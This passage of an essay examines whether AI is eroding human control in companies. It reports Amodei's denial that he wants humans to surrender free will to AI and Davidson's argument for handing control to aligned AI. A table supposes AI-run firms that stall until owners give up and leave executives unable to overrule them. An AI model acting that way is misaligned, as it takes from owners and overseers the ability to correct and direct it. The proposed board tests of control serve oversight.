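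Amodei replied on the day of the Axios report that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He wrote that gains in efficiency or security never justify giving up legitimacy or people's right to govern themselves. He also called letting AI govern "a terrible idea" (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will' to AI*). He distinguished this from letting AI complete a task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish, and had mixed views about that. He added that companies may need to limit how independently AI builds its successors, and to slow some uses so that people can adapt to losing jobs.

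Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, agreed with him about the slogans. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his previous remarks on the subject, though Castro reported that he had pointed to earlier essays and interviews in which he called for democratic oversight.

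Castro suggests that the two sides may be closer in practice than they sound. Amodei and Altman both reject handing society over to AI, and both run companies whose products do more and more work without people. Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is hard to apply inside a firm. Closing a factory is a business decision, but it governs the lives of workers who have no vote on it. An AI system that planned a company's production from start to finish would make such decisions as part of its task.

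Davidson favors a handover more than either chief executive does. He thinks it could be a grave mistake not to give control to well-aligned AI, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. For an owner, a lot depends on whether she could reverse the decision. Letting AI run her firm is delegation if she can still stop it, but otherwise she has given the firm away, even if the AI runs it well.

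### Signs to look for inside firms

Companies could already collect evidence on where control is going:

| What to observe | If control gathers at the top | If executives and owners lose it too |
|---|---|---|
| Executives who overrule AI advice | They do so when it matters to them, without a special penalty | They do so less and less, and suffer for it even when they had good reasons |
| An order to change the firm's goals against AI advice | The firm changes course | The firm hardly changes, or the executive withdraws the order |
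| Replacing a chief executive | The board appoints a person with the same powers | The successor mainly approves AI proposals |
| Owners who want a dividend or a sale | The firm carries out their decision | The firm delays until they give up |
| A supplier that raises prices or performs badly | The firm switches | The firm complains but stays |

Executives may rarely overrule AI just because its advice is good, so how often they overrule it is less informative than how they are treated when decisions go wrong. Suppose executives accept 190 AI recommendations in a year and overrule ten. Nineteen of the accepted recommendations and four of the executives' own choices turn out badly. If the board blames executives for the four but nobody for the nineteen, executives will learn to accept whatever the AI recommends. Even an executive who is 60% sure that the AI is wrong would then be better off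 accepting its recommendation.

Researchers should look at executives and owners separately. If shareholders insist that a company follow its AI's advice and dismiss a chief executive who refuses, they have used their own control to take away the executive's. To find out whether the owners still have real authority, researchers would need to see what happens when the owners want something the AI advises against.

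Once a year, a board could test whether it still has control by ordering a harmless change that the AI system recommends against, such as keeping an unprofitable trucking route open for six months. It could then send somebody to check that the trucks are running.
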